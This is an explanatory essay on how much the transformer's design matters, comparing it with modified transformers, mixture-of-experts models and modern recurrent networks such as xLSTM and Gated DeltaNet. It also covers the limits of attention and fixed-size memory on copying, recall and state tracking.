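These figures probably understate the benefit of the later changes somewhat. The early-style transformer kept several features that the 2017 model did not use, including GELU. The team also expects the benefit of rotary encoding to depend on text length, and their texts had only 128 tokens. Some of the changes make training more stable, which matters little in a tiny model but a great deal in a large one, where a failed run can waste months of work.

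Tests on larger models support the main finding. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tried more than 40 published changes on a transformer with about 220 million parameters. Most made no meaningful difference, and most of those that helped were minor changes or had been developed in the codebase the team used. The researchers suspected that many reported gains depended on implementation details.

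Five years later, *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 19 mostly newer changes. The team trained each version with 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens and averaged its accuracy over 12 tests. They also trained the unchanged model three times from different random starting points. These runs averaged 48.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Seven changes made no detectable difference. Six seemed to help and six to hurt, but after the team corrected for the number of comparisons, only two gains and five losses remained statistically significant.

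The largest gain, 0.9 points, came from Softpick, a version of softmax that sets small attention weights to exactly zero. Rearranging the normalization produced the other significant gain, 0.7 points, but models with that change failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

Some changes lowered accuracy much more. One replaced softmax with a function that computes each attention weight separately, so the weights no longer add up to 1. Loss rose by only 2.4%, but accuracy fell by 16 points to 32%, which is close to guessing because many of the tests are multiple-choice with two to four answers. This is strange for a model that predicts text almost as well as the original, and it may partly reflect a problem that arises only under the test conditions. Another softmax variant raised loss by 3.0% and lowered accuracy by 6 points, which is easier to believe.

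Zhao and colleagues did not tune the training settings for each change. This makes the comparison consistent, but it favours the standard transformer because researchers have spent years finding good settings for it.

### Better models and better data

Better training data may have contributed more than all of these refinements. An experiment published in September 2026 tried to separate the two effects by combining a model recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public dataset from each year. A recipe included the architecture, optimizer and other training settings. The oldest recipe came from GPT-2 and the newest from OLMo 2, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI. The datasets ranged from web pages linked and upvoted on Reddit to much larger collections filtered by trained classifiers.

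At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better recipes reduced the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 3.7, and better data reduced it by a factor of 12. The factor for recipes is larger than the 1.33 of Gundlach and colleagues, but it covers more changes and a larger scale, and is based on test scores instead of loss. Improving both together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 1.57 per year, or 15 over six years. The two kinds of improvement seem to overlap considerably, since independent gains would have multiplied to 44.

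The experimenters warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. Much of that work made larger training runs possible by saving memory and preventing training failures, and a test at 10¹⁹ operations would not show most of the benefit. Filtering may also help small models more than large ones, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text. The tests were mostly English multiple-choice questions, so datasets that resembled those questions had an advantage.

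The 2019 baseline was already a transformer, which is the most important limitation for judging whether the transformer was a deep insight. The factor of 3.7 measures how much researchers improved the design after adopting it, so it cannot show that switching to a different kind of architecture matters less than data.

### A change whose benefit grows with scale

The mixture-of-experts design, a later change, does not fit this pattern of small, fixed gains. Each block has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token, so the model can have far more parameters without doing more arithmetic per token. Noam Shazeer, who later worked on the transformer, introduced the modern version with colleagues in early 2017, in a language model built from LSTMs.

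Researchers at Ant Group trained over 300 models to measure how much compute mixture-of-experts models save over ordinary ("dense") transformers. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the saving rose as a power of the compute budget and as the router chose a smaller share of the experts. It predicts that, at 10²² operations, a model that uses about 3% of its experts at a time would be more than 7 times as compute-efficient as a dense one.

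To check this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which it used 0.85 billion for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, each on a trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model had a slightly lower loss and slightly better test scores, with about a seventh of the arithmetic. By the six-operations rule, its training took about 5 × 10²¹ operations, so the test was close to the scale of the prediction. It needed more memory, however, because it had nearly three times as many parameters to store.

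A single large comparison is better evidence for the size of the saving than for its growth, but Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, also report that the gap between mixture-of-experts and dense models widens as model size and training budget increase. They found that making each expert as large as an ordinary feed-forward layer, a common practice, was almost never the best choice. This may be part of the reason earlier results with less refined designs were lower.

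Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant saving of at most 2 times, based on earlier studies, and did not test it. If Tian and colleagues are right, that figure is much too low for large models. Both views are possible in theory. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) analyses when adding experts mainly changes the constant in a scaling law rather than the exponent. In those cases, the saving would stay about the same at every scale.

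Mixture of experts may not be the only change of this sort. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, many past improvements to language-model training reduced loss more at larger compute scales. Small experiments on single components would miss much of the value of such changes, just as small experiments understate the transformer's advantage over the LSTM.

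### Unimportant, or nearly right from the start

Most changes to the transformer do little, perhaps because architecture is unimportant and any reasonable network learns about as well as any other. Alternatively, the 2017 design may already have been close to the best of its kind, leaving little to improve.

In the test by Zhao and colleagues, five of the 19 changes did significant harm, although researchers had proposed all 19 as improvements. The losses were generally much larger than the gains. Even without the suspicious 16-point drop, two changes lost about 6 points each, while the best gained less than one. If architecture were unimportant, harmful changes should be about as rare as helpful ones. The results are roughly what one would expect if the design is already good and most changes make it worse. The steep slope of the early-style transformer also suggests this.

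Part of this result could come from the field adapting to the transformer. Researchers have chosen learning rates, optimizers and software that suit it, so any variant tested with them starts at a disadvantage. Dey and colleagues show that even a transformer with an unusual shape can be disadvantaged in this way. Adaptation cannot explain everything, though, because the 2017 model beat its rivals before the field had adapted to it.

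Some details of the original design left substantial room for improvement. Vaswani and his coauthors put normalization after each part of the block, and moving it produced the largest single gain in Gundlach's test. They also used one feed-forward network per block, where using a large set of experts now seems to cut the compute needed several-fold. But developers still use the overall arrangement, in which layers of self-attention and feed-forward networks each add their output to a running vector. The team chose it for translation models with at most 213 million parameters, and it is now used in models thousands of times larger.

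That durability is stronger evidence of a deep insight than the small effect of depth and width, which fits either explanation. But all of these experiments compared the transformer with similar designs. A design can be hard to improve by small changes even if a very different one works equally well.

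## Other architectures trained with modern methods

Small changes rarely improve the transformer, but it would still be replaceable if a design without attention could perform as well with similar compute. Between 2024 and 2026, several groups trained recurrent language models with up to 7 billion parameters, using the layer layout, optimizers and data developed for transformers. The largest of these models matched the transformer or did slightly better. This is surprising because the classic LSTM seems to need tens or hundreds of times more compute than a transformer.

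### Running a linear recurrence in parallel

An LSTM trains slowly because every gate takes the previous hidden state as an input. If the gates depend only on the current token, each entry of the memory follows the rule

*h*ₜ = *a*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*ₜ

and a program can compute every *a* and *b* in advance. As noted earlier, two steps of this kind merge into one: (*a*₁, *b*₁) followed by (*a*₂, *b*₂) has the same effect as the single step (*a*₂*a*₁, *a*₂*b*₁ + *b*₂). A parallel scan applies this rule in rounds until it has every state. The table shows a scan of four steps with invented numbers, starting from a memory of zero.

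| Step | (*a*, *b*) | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 4) | (0.5, 4) | (0.5, 4) |
| 2 | (0.5, 1) | (0.25, 3) | (0.25, 3) |
| 3 | (0.8, 2) | (0.4, 2.8) | (0.2, 4.4) |
| 4 | (0.5, 3) | (0.4, 4) | (0.1, 5.2) |

In the first round, the program merges each step with the one before it. Step 4 becomes (0.5 × 0.8, 0.5 × 2 + 3), or (0.4, 4). In the second round, it merges each result with the result two rows up. Step 4 becomes (0.4 × 0.25, 0.4 × 3 + 4), or (0.1, 5.2), and now covers all four steps. Because the memory started at zero, the second number in each final pair is the state at that step. Working through the steps in order gives the same states: 4, 3, 4.4 and 5.2.

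The merges in a round don't depend on each other, so a GPU can do them all at once. The scan does more arithmetic than the step-by-step method, but it finishes much sooner on a chip with thousands of arithmetic units.

Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, show how few changes an LSTM needs before a scan can train it. They remove the previous hidden state from the gates and from the candidate content. They also drop the two tanh functions, which had kept the values in a fixed range. Finally they drop the output gate, which makes the hidden state and the cell state identical. Leaving out the constant terms, the result is

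*f*ₜ = σ(*W*₁*x*ₜ), *i*ₜ = σ(*W*₂*x*ₜ), *g*ₜ = *W*₃*x*ₜ

*h*ₜ = *f*ₜ ⊙ *h*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ ⊙ *g*ₜ

The minLSTM has 38% of the parameters of an ordinary LSTM layer when the memory and the input are the same size, and 15% when the memory is four times as large. In its developers' tests, it took about as long to train as Mamba, a recurrent design newer than the LSTM.

For some tasks, Feng and colleagues also rescale the two gates to add up to 1. The update then has the same form as in the quasi-recurrent networks of 2016, which researchers could train with a parallel scan by September 2017. A parallel relative of the LSTM was therefore available almost as early as the transformer, but researchers took years to find out how well such a network would do in a large language model.

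Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba, the best-known recurrent alternative to the transformer, in 2023. It is a state-space model that updates its memory by *h*ₜ = *A*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *B*ₜ*x*ₜ. Earlier state-space models used the same *A* and *B* for every token. Mamba computes them from the current token, so an important word can change the memory a lot and a filler word can leave it almost unchanged. *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) describes several related architectures. RWKV rewrites attention as a linear recurrence, RetNet replaces the softmax with a fixed rate of decay, and Hyena uses very long convolutions. All of them need custom GPU code, because a standard deep-learning framework would run a recurrence one step at a time.

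### Nonlinear memories and Newton's method

A scan works only if the update is linear in the memory. The gates of a true LSTM depend on its own previous output, so its steps don't merge into a single step of the same form. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025), from Apple, gets around this with Newton's method, a standard way of solving equations by repeated correction. The method treats the states at all positions as unknowns in one large system of equations, starts with a guess for each, and improves all the guesses together.

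Suppose a toy network has the update *h*ₜ = tanh(0.5*h*ₜ₋₁ + 1) and a starting state of zero. Its true states at the first three steps are 0.7616, 0.8811 and 0.8938. The program first sets the previous state to zero at every step, which gives a guess of 0.7616 for all three. Feeding each guess into the next step produces 0.8811 at steps 2 and 3, about 0.1195 higher than the guesses for those steps.

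Correcting step 2 also changes what step 3 should be. Near the current guess, a small change in one state changes the next by about 0.112 times as much. The corrections therefore follow a linear recurrence,

δ₃ = 0.112 × δ₂ + 0.1195

and a parallel scan can solve it. With δ₂ = 0.1195, the correction at step 3 is 0.1329 and the new estimate is 0.8945, within 0.001 of the true value. A second round of corrections removes almost all of the remaining error.

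In theory the method might need as many rounds as there are tokens, which would make it useless, but Danieli and colleagues found that three rounds were enough for their networks at every stage of training. Their program ran up to 665 times faster than a simple step-by-step version.

In a real network the number 0.112 becomes a matrix, because every entry of the memory can affect every other. For a memory of 1,024 entries and a text of 2,048 tokens, these matrices would hold about 2.1 billion numbers. Danieli and his coauthors avoided this by changing the LSTM and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), a 2014 simplification of the LSTM with two gates and one state. In their versions, each entry's gates depend only on the current token and that entry's own past. The matrices then have non-zero numbers only on the diagonal for the GRU, or on a few diagonals for the LSTM, and the feed-forward layers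 combine the entries.

In *M²RNN*, Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026) object that this restriction gives up much of what a nonlinear memory can compute. They also point out that nobody knows in advance how many rounds a new design will need, so running the steps in order may sometimes be faster. Their own nonlinear network runs its steps in order, and they recommend using it in only a few layers.

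Another approach avoids running the recurrence during most of training. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) describes training a recurrent network to imitate an encoder. On TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories, larger recurrent networks came closer to the encoder's performance. It is hard to tell from such easy text whether the method would work for a general language model.

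### Comparisons at larger scale

Before Mamba, the evidence mostly favoured the transformer. Yi Tay and colleagues at Google compared ten architectures in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), including several transformer variants and some convolutional networks. The ranking changed with model size. The ordinary transformer was not the best at every size, but it improved most reliably as models grew. They did not test an LSTM or a state-space model.

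Research on images had already shown that convolutional networks, an older design, could match transformers. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about four billion labelled images, with compute budgets similar to those of the best vision transformers, and reached similar accuracy. Many researchers had believed that convolutional networks matched transformers on small image datasets but fell behind on very large ones, but the transformer's apparent advantage had come largely from unequal training.

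For language, Danieli and colleagues trained four designs at four sizes on the same web text, in passages of 2,048 tokens. They tried several learning rates for each design and size. The table gives the perplexities.

| Parameters | Transformer | Simplified LSTM | Simplified GRU | Mamba2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 17.00 | 18.40 | 18.56 | 16.49 |
| 1 billion | 12.90 | 13.11 | 13.20 | 12.26 |
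| 2.9 billion | 10.97 | 10.87 | 10.92 | 10.13 |
| 7 billion | 9.55 | 9.16 | 9.19 | 8.62 |

Mamba2, a revised version of Mamba, did best at every size. The LSTM and GRU started behind the transformer and passed it between 1 and 3 billion parameters, whereas Gundlach and colleagues had found that the classic LSTM falls further behind with scale. The two recurrent models may have passed the transformer because their memory grows with model size. The GRU had 24 layers of 1,024 entries at the smallest size and 32 layers of 4,096 at the largest, so its memory grew more than fivefold while the texts stayed the same length.

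To close the gap between 9.55 and 9.16, the transformer would have needed about 1.7 times more compute. This estimate is based on its improvement from 2.9 to 7 billion parameters, where about six times more compute lowered its loss by 5.8%. But each training step took 715 milliseconds with the LSTM and 520 with the transformer, so most of the LSTM's advantage disappears when measured in GPU hours. On the benchmark tests the LSTM was slightly ahead overall, scoring higher in seven of ten comparisons and averaging 49.8% against 49.0%. It did better on questions about science and everyday physics, but worse on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, with 57.7% against 61.5%.

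Mishra and colleagues provide a partial replication. Tri Dao, who co-invented Mamba, is a co-author, but the comparison included an ordinary transformer and a GRU. They trained each design on the same 100 billion tokens, in the same order, in passages of 4,096 tokens. At 410 million parameters, the GRU's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 25.8 and the transformer's was 23.3. In a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, of which each token used 1.1 billion, the GRU was slightly ahead of the transformer, at 14.8 against 14.9, and Mamba2 reached 13.7.

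In both studies, a gated recurrent network starts behind and catches up. But the replication trained every design at the same learning rate, about a tenth of the rate that worked best for the 7-billion-parameter transformer in *ParaRNN*, so a difference of 0.1 means little. Its speed measurements suggest that the GRU trained at less than half the transformer's speed.

### xLSTM and Gated DeltaNet

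*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these comparisons, with 672 training runs. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters and trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. The largest run took 8.5 × 10²² operations.

Despite its name, the xLSTM they tested is closer to Schmidhuber's fast weights than to the LSTM of the 1990s. Its memory is a matrix, and at each step the program adds the outer product of a value and a key:

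*C*ₜ = *f*ₜ*C*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ*v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ

The forget gate *f*ₜ and input gate *i*ₜ come from the LSTM. Since neither depends on the memory, the update is linear and can run in parallel.

xLSTM had a lower loss than a transformer built like Meta's Llama 2 at every level of compute tested. When the total loss was fitted as a power of compute, without subtracting an irreducible part, the exponent at about 22 training tokens per parameter was 0.050 for the transformer and 0.047 for xLSTM. With more tokens per parameter, the exponent ranged from 0.047 to 0.049 for the transformer and from 0.046 to 0.047 for xLSTM.

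The transformer's slope was therefore the same as xLSTM's or slightly steeper. If the difference between 0.050 and 0.047 is real, xLSTM's compute-equivalent gain shrinks by about 14% with every tenfold increase in compute.

The difference in slope may arise because long texts add proportionally more arithmetic to small transformers than to wider ones. The researchers trained most models on texts of 8,192 tokens and counted the arithmetic needed to compare every pair of tokens. By the rule of thumb given earlier, these comparisons take twice as much arithmetic as the rest of the model when vectors have 512 entries, but only a quarter as much when they have 4,096. Still, xLSTM also did better on texts of 2,048 tokens, where the comparisons take much less arithmetic.

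xLSTM was also cheaper to run. After a prompt of about 16,000 tokens, it produced its first token in 30 to 50% less time than a transformer of the same size. From then on, the largest xLSTM took less time per token than the smallest transformer.

There are reasons to be cautious about the results in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*. Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, co-wrote the paper, and he and two of his co-authors are affiliated with NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM. Beck and colleagues also trained both designs with settings adapted from an earlier xLSTM model. Most comparisons favour the transformer because researchers have spent years tuning its settings, but in this one xLSTM probably had the advantage.

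Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, give the transformer the advantage instead. They work mainly at the Allen Institute for AI, and their baseline was the institute's own transformer, Olmo 3. They compared it with a purely recurrent version that uses Gated DeltaNet, another descendant of fast weights. (They also tested a hybrid of the two.) Its update is

*S*ₜ = α*ₜS*ₜ₋₁(*I* − 2β*ₜk*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ) + *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ

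where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The factor αₜ makes old memories fade. When 2βₜ is 1 and the key has length 1, the bracket erases whatever the memory held under that key before the program adds the new value. A plain fast-weight update would leave the old value in place and mix the two.

The researchers trained each design at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with five amounts of data per size and the same settings throughout. The recurrent model had consistently lower loss than the transformer at equal compute. The scaling exponents were too uncertain to tell apart.

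Their projections for single model sizes are less clear. To reach a loss of 2.474 with 1 billion parameters, a recurrent model would need about 1.2 times as many tokens as a transformer. With 70 billion parameters, the transformer would need about 1.7 times as many as the recurrent model, but that size is 70 times larger than any model used in the fit. When Merrill and colleagues checked the transformer's formula against a finished model with 32 billion parameters, the predicted loss was off by 1.7%. That error is small for a forecast, but about as large as the difference in loss between the LSTM and the transformer in the largest *ParaRNN* models.

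### Why the classic LSTM did so much worse

The 7-billion-parameter LSTM in *ParaRNN* took about 5.6 × 10²¹ operations to train. The formula of Gundlach and colleagues implies that a transformer would need nearly 300 times less compute to match a classic LSTM trained with that many operations, but the LSTM in *ParaRNN* was ahead of the transformer. The results are compatible because the experiments tested very different networks, as the table shows.

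| Study | Recurrent part | Surrounding network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | One full LSTM layer | No feed-forward layers | Transformer needs 8 to 29 times less compute |
| Pöppel and colleagues | Full LSTM layers | Transformer blocks | Transformer clearly ahead |
| Danieli and colleagues | Simplified LSTM | Transformer blocks with a convolution and extra gating | LSTM behind at 1 billion parameters, ahead at 7 billion |
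| Mishra and colleagues | GRU | Transformer blocks | GRU behind at 410 million, about equal at 7 billion |
| Beck and colleagues | Matrix memory with linear updates | Transformer-like blocks | xLSTM ahead at all budgets |
| Merrill and colleagues | Matrix memory with linear updates | Transformer blocks | Recurrent model ahead at equal compute |

Every model that caught up with the transformer used most of its design. A modern recurrent model has dozens of layers, usually alternating with feed-forward networks, and residual connections and normalization keep the stack trainable. Mamba2 is a partial exception, since it merges the recurrent layer and the feed-forward network into a single block and stacks twice as many blocks. The LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues tested had a single recurrent layer, and most of its parameters were in the table of token vectors. Much of the compute gap they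 measured may therefore come from the surrounding network rather than from recurrence itself.

The surrounding network can't be the whole explanation, though. Pöppel and colleagues put full LSTM layers into transformer blocks, and the loss of their best version was still about 0.20 higher than the transformer's. Among the smallest models in *ParaRNN*, which used a similar amount of compute, the LSTM's loss was only 0.08 higher than the transformer's, even though that LSTM was simpler.

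The simpler recurrence probably did not cause the improvement. Danieli and colleagues had also added a short convolution and an output gate, both taken from Mamba. The convolution gives each position direct access to the few tokens before it. They also tuned the learning rate for each design. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these changes mattered most, and an experiment that removed the changes one at a time would be more informative.

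Memory size seems to matter too. Mishra and colleagues compared four simple recurrent networks of about 410 million parameters. The table gives their perplexities on Wikipedia text.

| Memory per layer | Without forget gate | With forget gate |
|---|---|---|
| Vector of 1,360 numbers | 33.5 | 27.0 |
| Matrices totalling 86,016 numbers | 26.4 | 23.0 |

In the main comparison, the transformer of similar size scored 23.3, so a nonlinear recurrent network with a large memory could match it even at this scale. Mishra and his coauthors conclude that older recurrent networks did badly because their memories were too small, not because their updates were nonlinear. In these results, adding a forget gate helped almost as much as enlarging the memory, and LSTMs have had forget gates since about 2000.

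A matrix memory is easy to enlarge. The outer product of a 64-entry key and a 16-entry value fills 1,024 places in it, but the network only has to compute the 80 numbers in the key and value. Enlarging an LSTM's vector memory is much harder, because the matrix that connects the old state to the new one grows with the square of the vector's length.

The classic LSTM's disadvantage, then, comes from its shallow network, small memory, older training methods and recurrence. Replacing it with the transformer changed most of these at once. The compute savings that Gundlach and colleagues measured are real for that comparison, but they do not isolate attention's contribution.

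### The hardware lottery

Perhaps the transformer succeeded because it suited the available chips. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued more generally that a research idea can win out over equally good ones because it fits existing hardware and software. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had worked out most of the basic algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but neural networks became dominant only after 2012, when GPUs designed for video games made them practical.

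The history of recurrent networks fits this argument quite well, because many of their disadvantages came from a mismatch with the hardware. The matrix units in recent NVIDIA GPUs multiply blocks of fixed size, often 16 by 16. A common way to run an LSTM on them assigns each row of a block to a different text, so a GPU with room for only four texts leaves 12 of the 16 rows empty and wastes 75% of the computation. Large models take up so much memory that they often leave room for only a few texts.

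Recurrent networks have since improved partly by adapting to the same chips. Mishra and colleagues chose a memory of 64 by 16 numbers per head so that each step fills the matrix units, regardless of the number of texts. Mamba and *ParaRNN* both depend on hand-written GPU programs. Anyone who tried the same designs with standard software would have found them slow and might well have given up.

Hardware does not fully explain the transformer's success in 2017. ByteNet and ConvS2S also avoided recurrence, using convolutions that run very efficiently on GPUs, but the transformer translated better than both. Vaswani and colleagues trained it on P100 chips, which lacked specialized matrix units. Most estimates of the transformer's advantage over the LSTM count arithmetic operations, so they would be the same on any chip.

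Hooker's argument may explain the transformer's continued dominance better than its initial success. Once most developers used transformers, chip designers and programmers had good reason to optimize for them, and those optimizations made every alternative look worse. Developers now have to rewrite software for a new design before they can measure its speed fairly, so the design must first seem good enough to justify that work.

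Someone who believes in deep insights could also accept the argument and still give the transformer credit, because an idea can be valuable without being the best on every possible machine. In 2017 it was useful to know which operation would make the most of a GPU, and several capable teams had looked for one. But this insight is about how well algorithms fit chips, so it would tell us less about intelligence than the kind of insight Yudkowsky had in mind.

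### Attention or the network around it

If attention has good substitutes, the insight might lie in the rest of the design. Beck and colleagues support this with their finding that, at the best model size for each compute budget, transformers and xLSTMs fell close to a single curve relating loss to the number of parameters. The two designs did about equally well at the same size, and xLSTM was ahead mainly because its sequence mixer needed less compute, which left more for a larger model. On this view, the important idea was to alternate a parallel sequence mixer with feed-forward layers in a deep stack, and almost any good mixer would work.

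But ByteNet already fitted that description in 2016, and it translated much worse than the transformer, partly because it worked with single characters. Another difference is that a convolution gives a token the same weight whatever the token is, while attention sets the weight according to content.

Like attention, the recurrent models that now rival the transformer select information according to its content. In Mamba, xLSTM and Gated DeltaNet, the current token determines what the memory keeps and discards. Gated DeltaNet and xLSTM even use queries, keys and values, and are so closely related to attention that it is debatable whether they replace it. The simplified LSTM and GRU are better evidence that attention can be replaced, because they also set their gates according to content but have no keys or queries.

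The evidence from language therefore suggests that three properties matter in combination: the mixer works in parallel during training, its weights depend on content, and it sits in a deep stack with feed-forward layers. Quasi-recurrent networks had the first two in 2016, but their developers used only a few layers. The transformer seems to have been the first language model to combine all three, though several other mixers could have filled the role of attention. For images, Smith and colleagues' result suggests that content-dependent weights may be unnecessary.

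This makes the transformer replaceable today, at least for models of up to 7 billion parameters, judged by average loss. It is much less certain that it was replaceable in 2017. The recurrent designs took about six more years to catch up, and their developers could copy the transformer's blocks, its training settings and the datasets built for it. Without that example, a field still using shallow LSTMs might have taken longer to try a deep stack of simple recurrent layers. But the parallel scan and the simplified gates already existed, and many more people would have been working on recurrent networks.

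Developers' choices suggest that recurrent layers cannot fully replace attention. NVIDIA, Alibaba's Qwen team and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have all put recurrent layers into large language models but kept some attention layers. Removing the remaining attention layers would have saved more memory, so they presumably found that attention helps in ways that average loss does not capture.

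## What attention can do that a fixed-size memory cannot, and the reverse

Two models with the same average loss can make different mistakes. Nearby words or general knowledge are enough to predict most tokens in ordinary text, and good language models do this about equally well. Attention is better at predicting tokens that depend on an exact detail from much earlier, such as a phone number. Recurrence can be better when a token depends on the outcome of many changes in a row, such as where a chess piece stands after forty moves. Some of these differences would remain however long developers trained the weaker design.

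### Copying a long string

A memory of *b* bits can be in 2^*b* states. Suppose a recurrent network with such a memory reads *n* random bits and then has to write them out again. After reading, its output depends only on the state of its memory, so it can produce at most 2^*b* different answers. There are 2^*n* possible strings, so it copies at most a fraction 2^(*b* − *n*) of them correctly, whatever its training or update rule. With a 10-bit memory, that is at most half of all 11-bit strings and about one in a thousand 20-bit strings.

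The memories in real models are much larger. One Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid, the model that Merrill and colleagues trained, has 30 heads that each store a 96-by-192 matrix. At 16 bits per entry, the layer holds about 8.8 million bits. A token chosen at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries 16.6 bits, so the counting limit for this layer is about 530,000 tokens. The model has many such layers.

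In practice, recurrent models make copying errors on far shorter texts, because they can't store information that densely. The associations in a head begin to interfere once it holds more keys than each key has entries (96 here), as in other fast-weight memories.

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proved that a two-layer transformer can copy strings of exponential length. One way to copy is to take the last few tokens written, find where they occur in the original, and write the token that follows. This works unless the same short sequence occurs twice. A random string of 300 letters has about 45,000 pairs of positions, and there are 11.9 million possible five-letter sequences, so the chance of a repeat is about 0.4%. Matching six letters instead of five would allow a string about five times as long with the same chance of a repeat.

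In their experiments, transformers learned to copy more efficiently and generalized better than recurrent models with a fixed-size memory. Pretrained transformers also did far better than pretrained state-space models at copying and retrieving information from a prompt. Recurrent designs have improved since early 2024, so the gap may be smaller now, but the counting limit still applies to them.

This difference in kind is older than the transformer. Bahdanau's 2014 translator and the LSTM that Cheng and colleagues built in 2016 already had memories that grew with the text. Copying is therefore evidence that attention was a deep insight, but not that removing recurrence in 2017 was one.

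### Recalling a detail from the prompt

Language models rarely need to copy a whole text, but they often need to recall one part of it. If a story introduces a character called Zorvan Pell, a model that later reads "Zorvan" should predict "Pell", even though it never saw the name in training. Researchers call this associative recall. They often test it by giving the model a list of pairs, such as A 4, B 3, C 6, and asking which numbers came after B and A.

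In *Zoology* (2023), Simran Arora and colleagues trained 17 language models, some with attention and some with gated convolutions, to measure how much recall matters for ordinary text. The best convolutional models were up to 2.1 perplexity points worse than the attention models, and differences in associative recall explained 82% of the gap. On recall, an attention model with 70 million parameters beat a convolutional one with 1.4 billion.

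The 82% figure does not apply to newer recurrent models, which select information by content and so look things up better than convolutions do. Danieli and colleagues tested single layers of four designs on recall and two other tasks, *k*-hop and parity. In *k*-hop, the model must chain several lookups, starting each from the previous result. In parity, it must determine whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones.

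| Single layer | Associative recall | *k*-hop | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 78% | 53% |
| Mamba2 | 100% | 98% | 51% |
| Simplified GRU | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Simplified LSTM | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All four designs had perfect recall, so a fixed-size memory is enough when there are few pairs to remember. Its recall suffers when the prompt contains more details than it can keep apart, and when nothing indicates in advance which will matter. This fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that LSTMs fell behind transformers later in a passage.

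Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic identified a mechanism for recall in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). It requires two attention layers. A head in the earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "Pell" also records that "Zorvan" came before. When "Zorvan" appears again, a head in the later layer, which the researchers called an induction head, attends to the position with that record and raises the probability of "Pell" as the next token.

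The same mechanism may support learning from the prompt, as when a model is given three questions with answers and then answers a fourth in the same style. Olsson and colleagues measured this ability by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. It improved abruptly early in training, just as induction heads formed. One-layer models, which cannot form these heads, showed no such jump. In small models without feed-forward layers, removing the heads greatly reduced the ability. The evidence for large models was weaker, mostly that the heads and the ability appeared together. Some heads in larger models also matched items that were similar but not identical, such as a phrase and its translation.

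The one-layer test put the transformer at a disadvantage on *k*-hop because an induction head needs an earlier layer to prepare its keys. Adding layers may even reverse the ranking. Alman and Yu (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, cite a proof that transformers can solve *k*-hop while a family of faster approximations to attention cannot. The one-layer scores are better evidence about what each operation can do alone than about models with dozens of layers.

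### Keeping track of a changing state

A recurrent network can solve parity with one bit of memory, which it flips whenever it reads a one. A transformer has no running state, so it has to work out the answer from all the positions together, in a fixed number of layers.

Such a computation is possible in principle. A device could have one detector that switches on if the string contains at least one 1, another that switches on for at least two, and so on. Alternately adding and subtracting the detectors' outputs, starting with addition, gives 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one. With three 1s, for example, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1. Longer strings require more detectors, but two layers are always enough.

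TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size, built from gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. Mishra and colleagues explain that transformers that answer without writing out any reasoning can solve only problems in TC⁰. Parity is in TC⁰, so the transformer's score of 53%, barely above guessing, is evidence about what a single layer learns easily, not about a limit on transformers in general.

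Mamba2 also failed at parity. Danieli and colleagues attribute this to its linear updates, but a linear recurrence can solve parity. The recurrence *h*ₜ = *a*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ does so if *a*ₜ is −1 when the input is 1 and 1 when the input is 0, because the sign of *h* then flips at every 1. Mamba2's multipliers are always positive, so its memory can fade but can't change sign in this way.

Problems where order matters are harder. Suppose five cups stand in a row, each hiding a different object, and someone swaps two cups at a time. The final arrangement depends on the order of the swaps, so counting the swaps of each type is not enough to find it. Tracking arrangements of five objects is complete for a class called NC¹, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class. NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input's length.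 Mishra and colleagues point out that following chess moves or the steps of a program is at least this hard.

If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes, a transformer cannot do these tasks. Most theorists believe the classes are different, but nobody has proved it.

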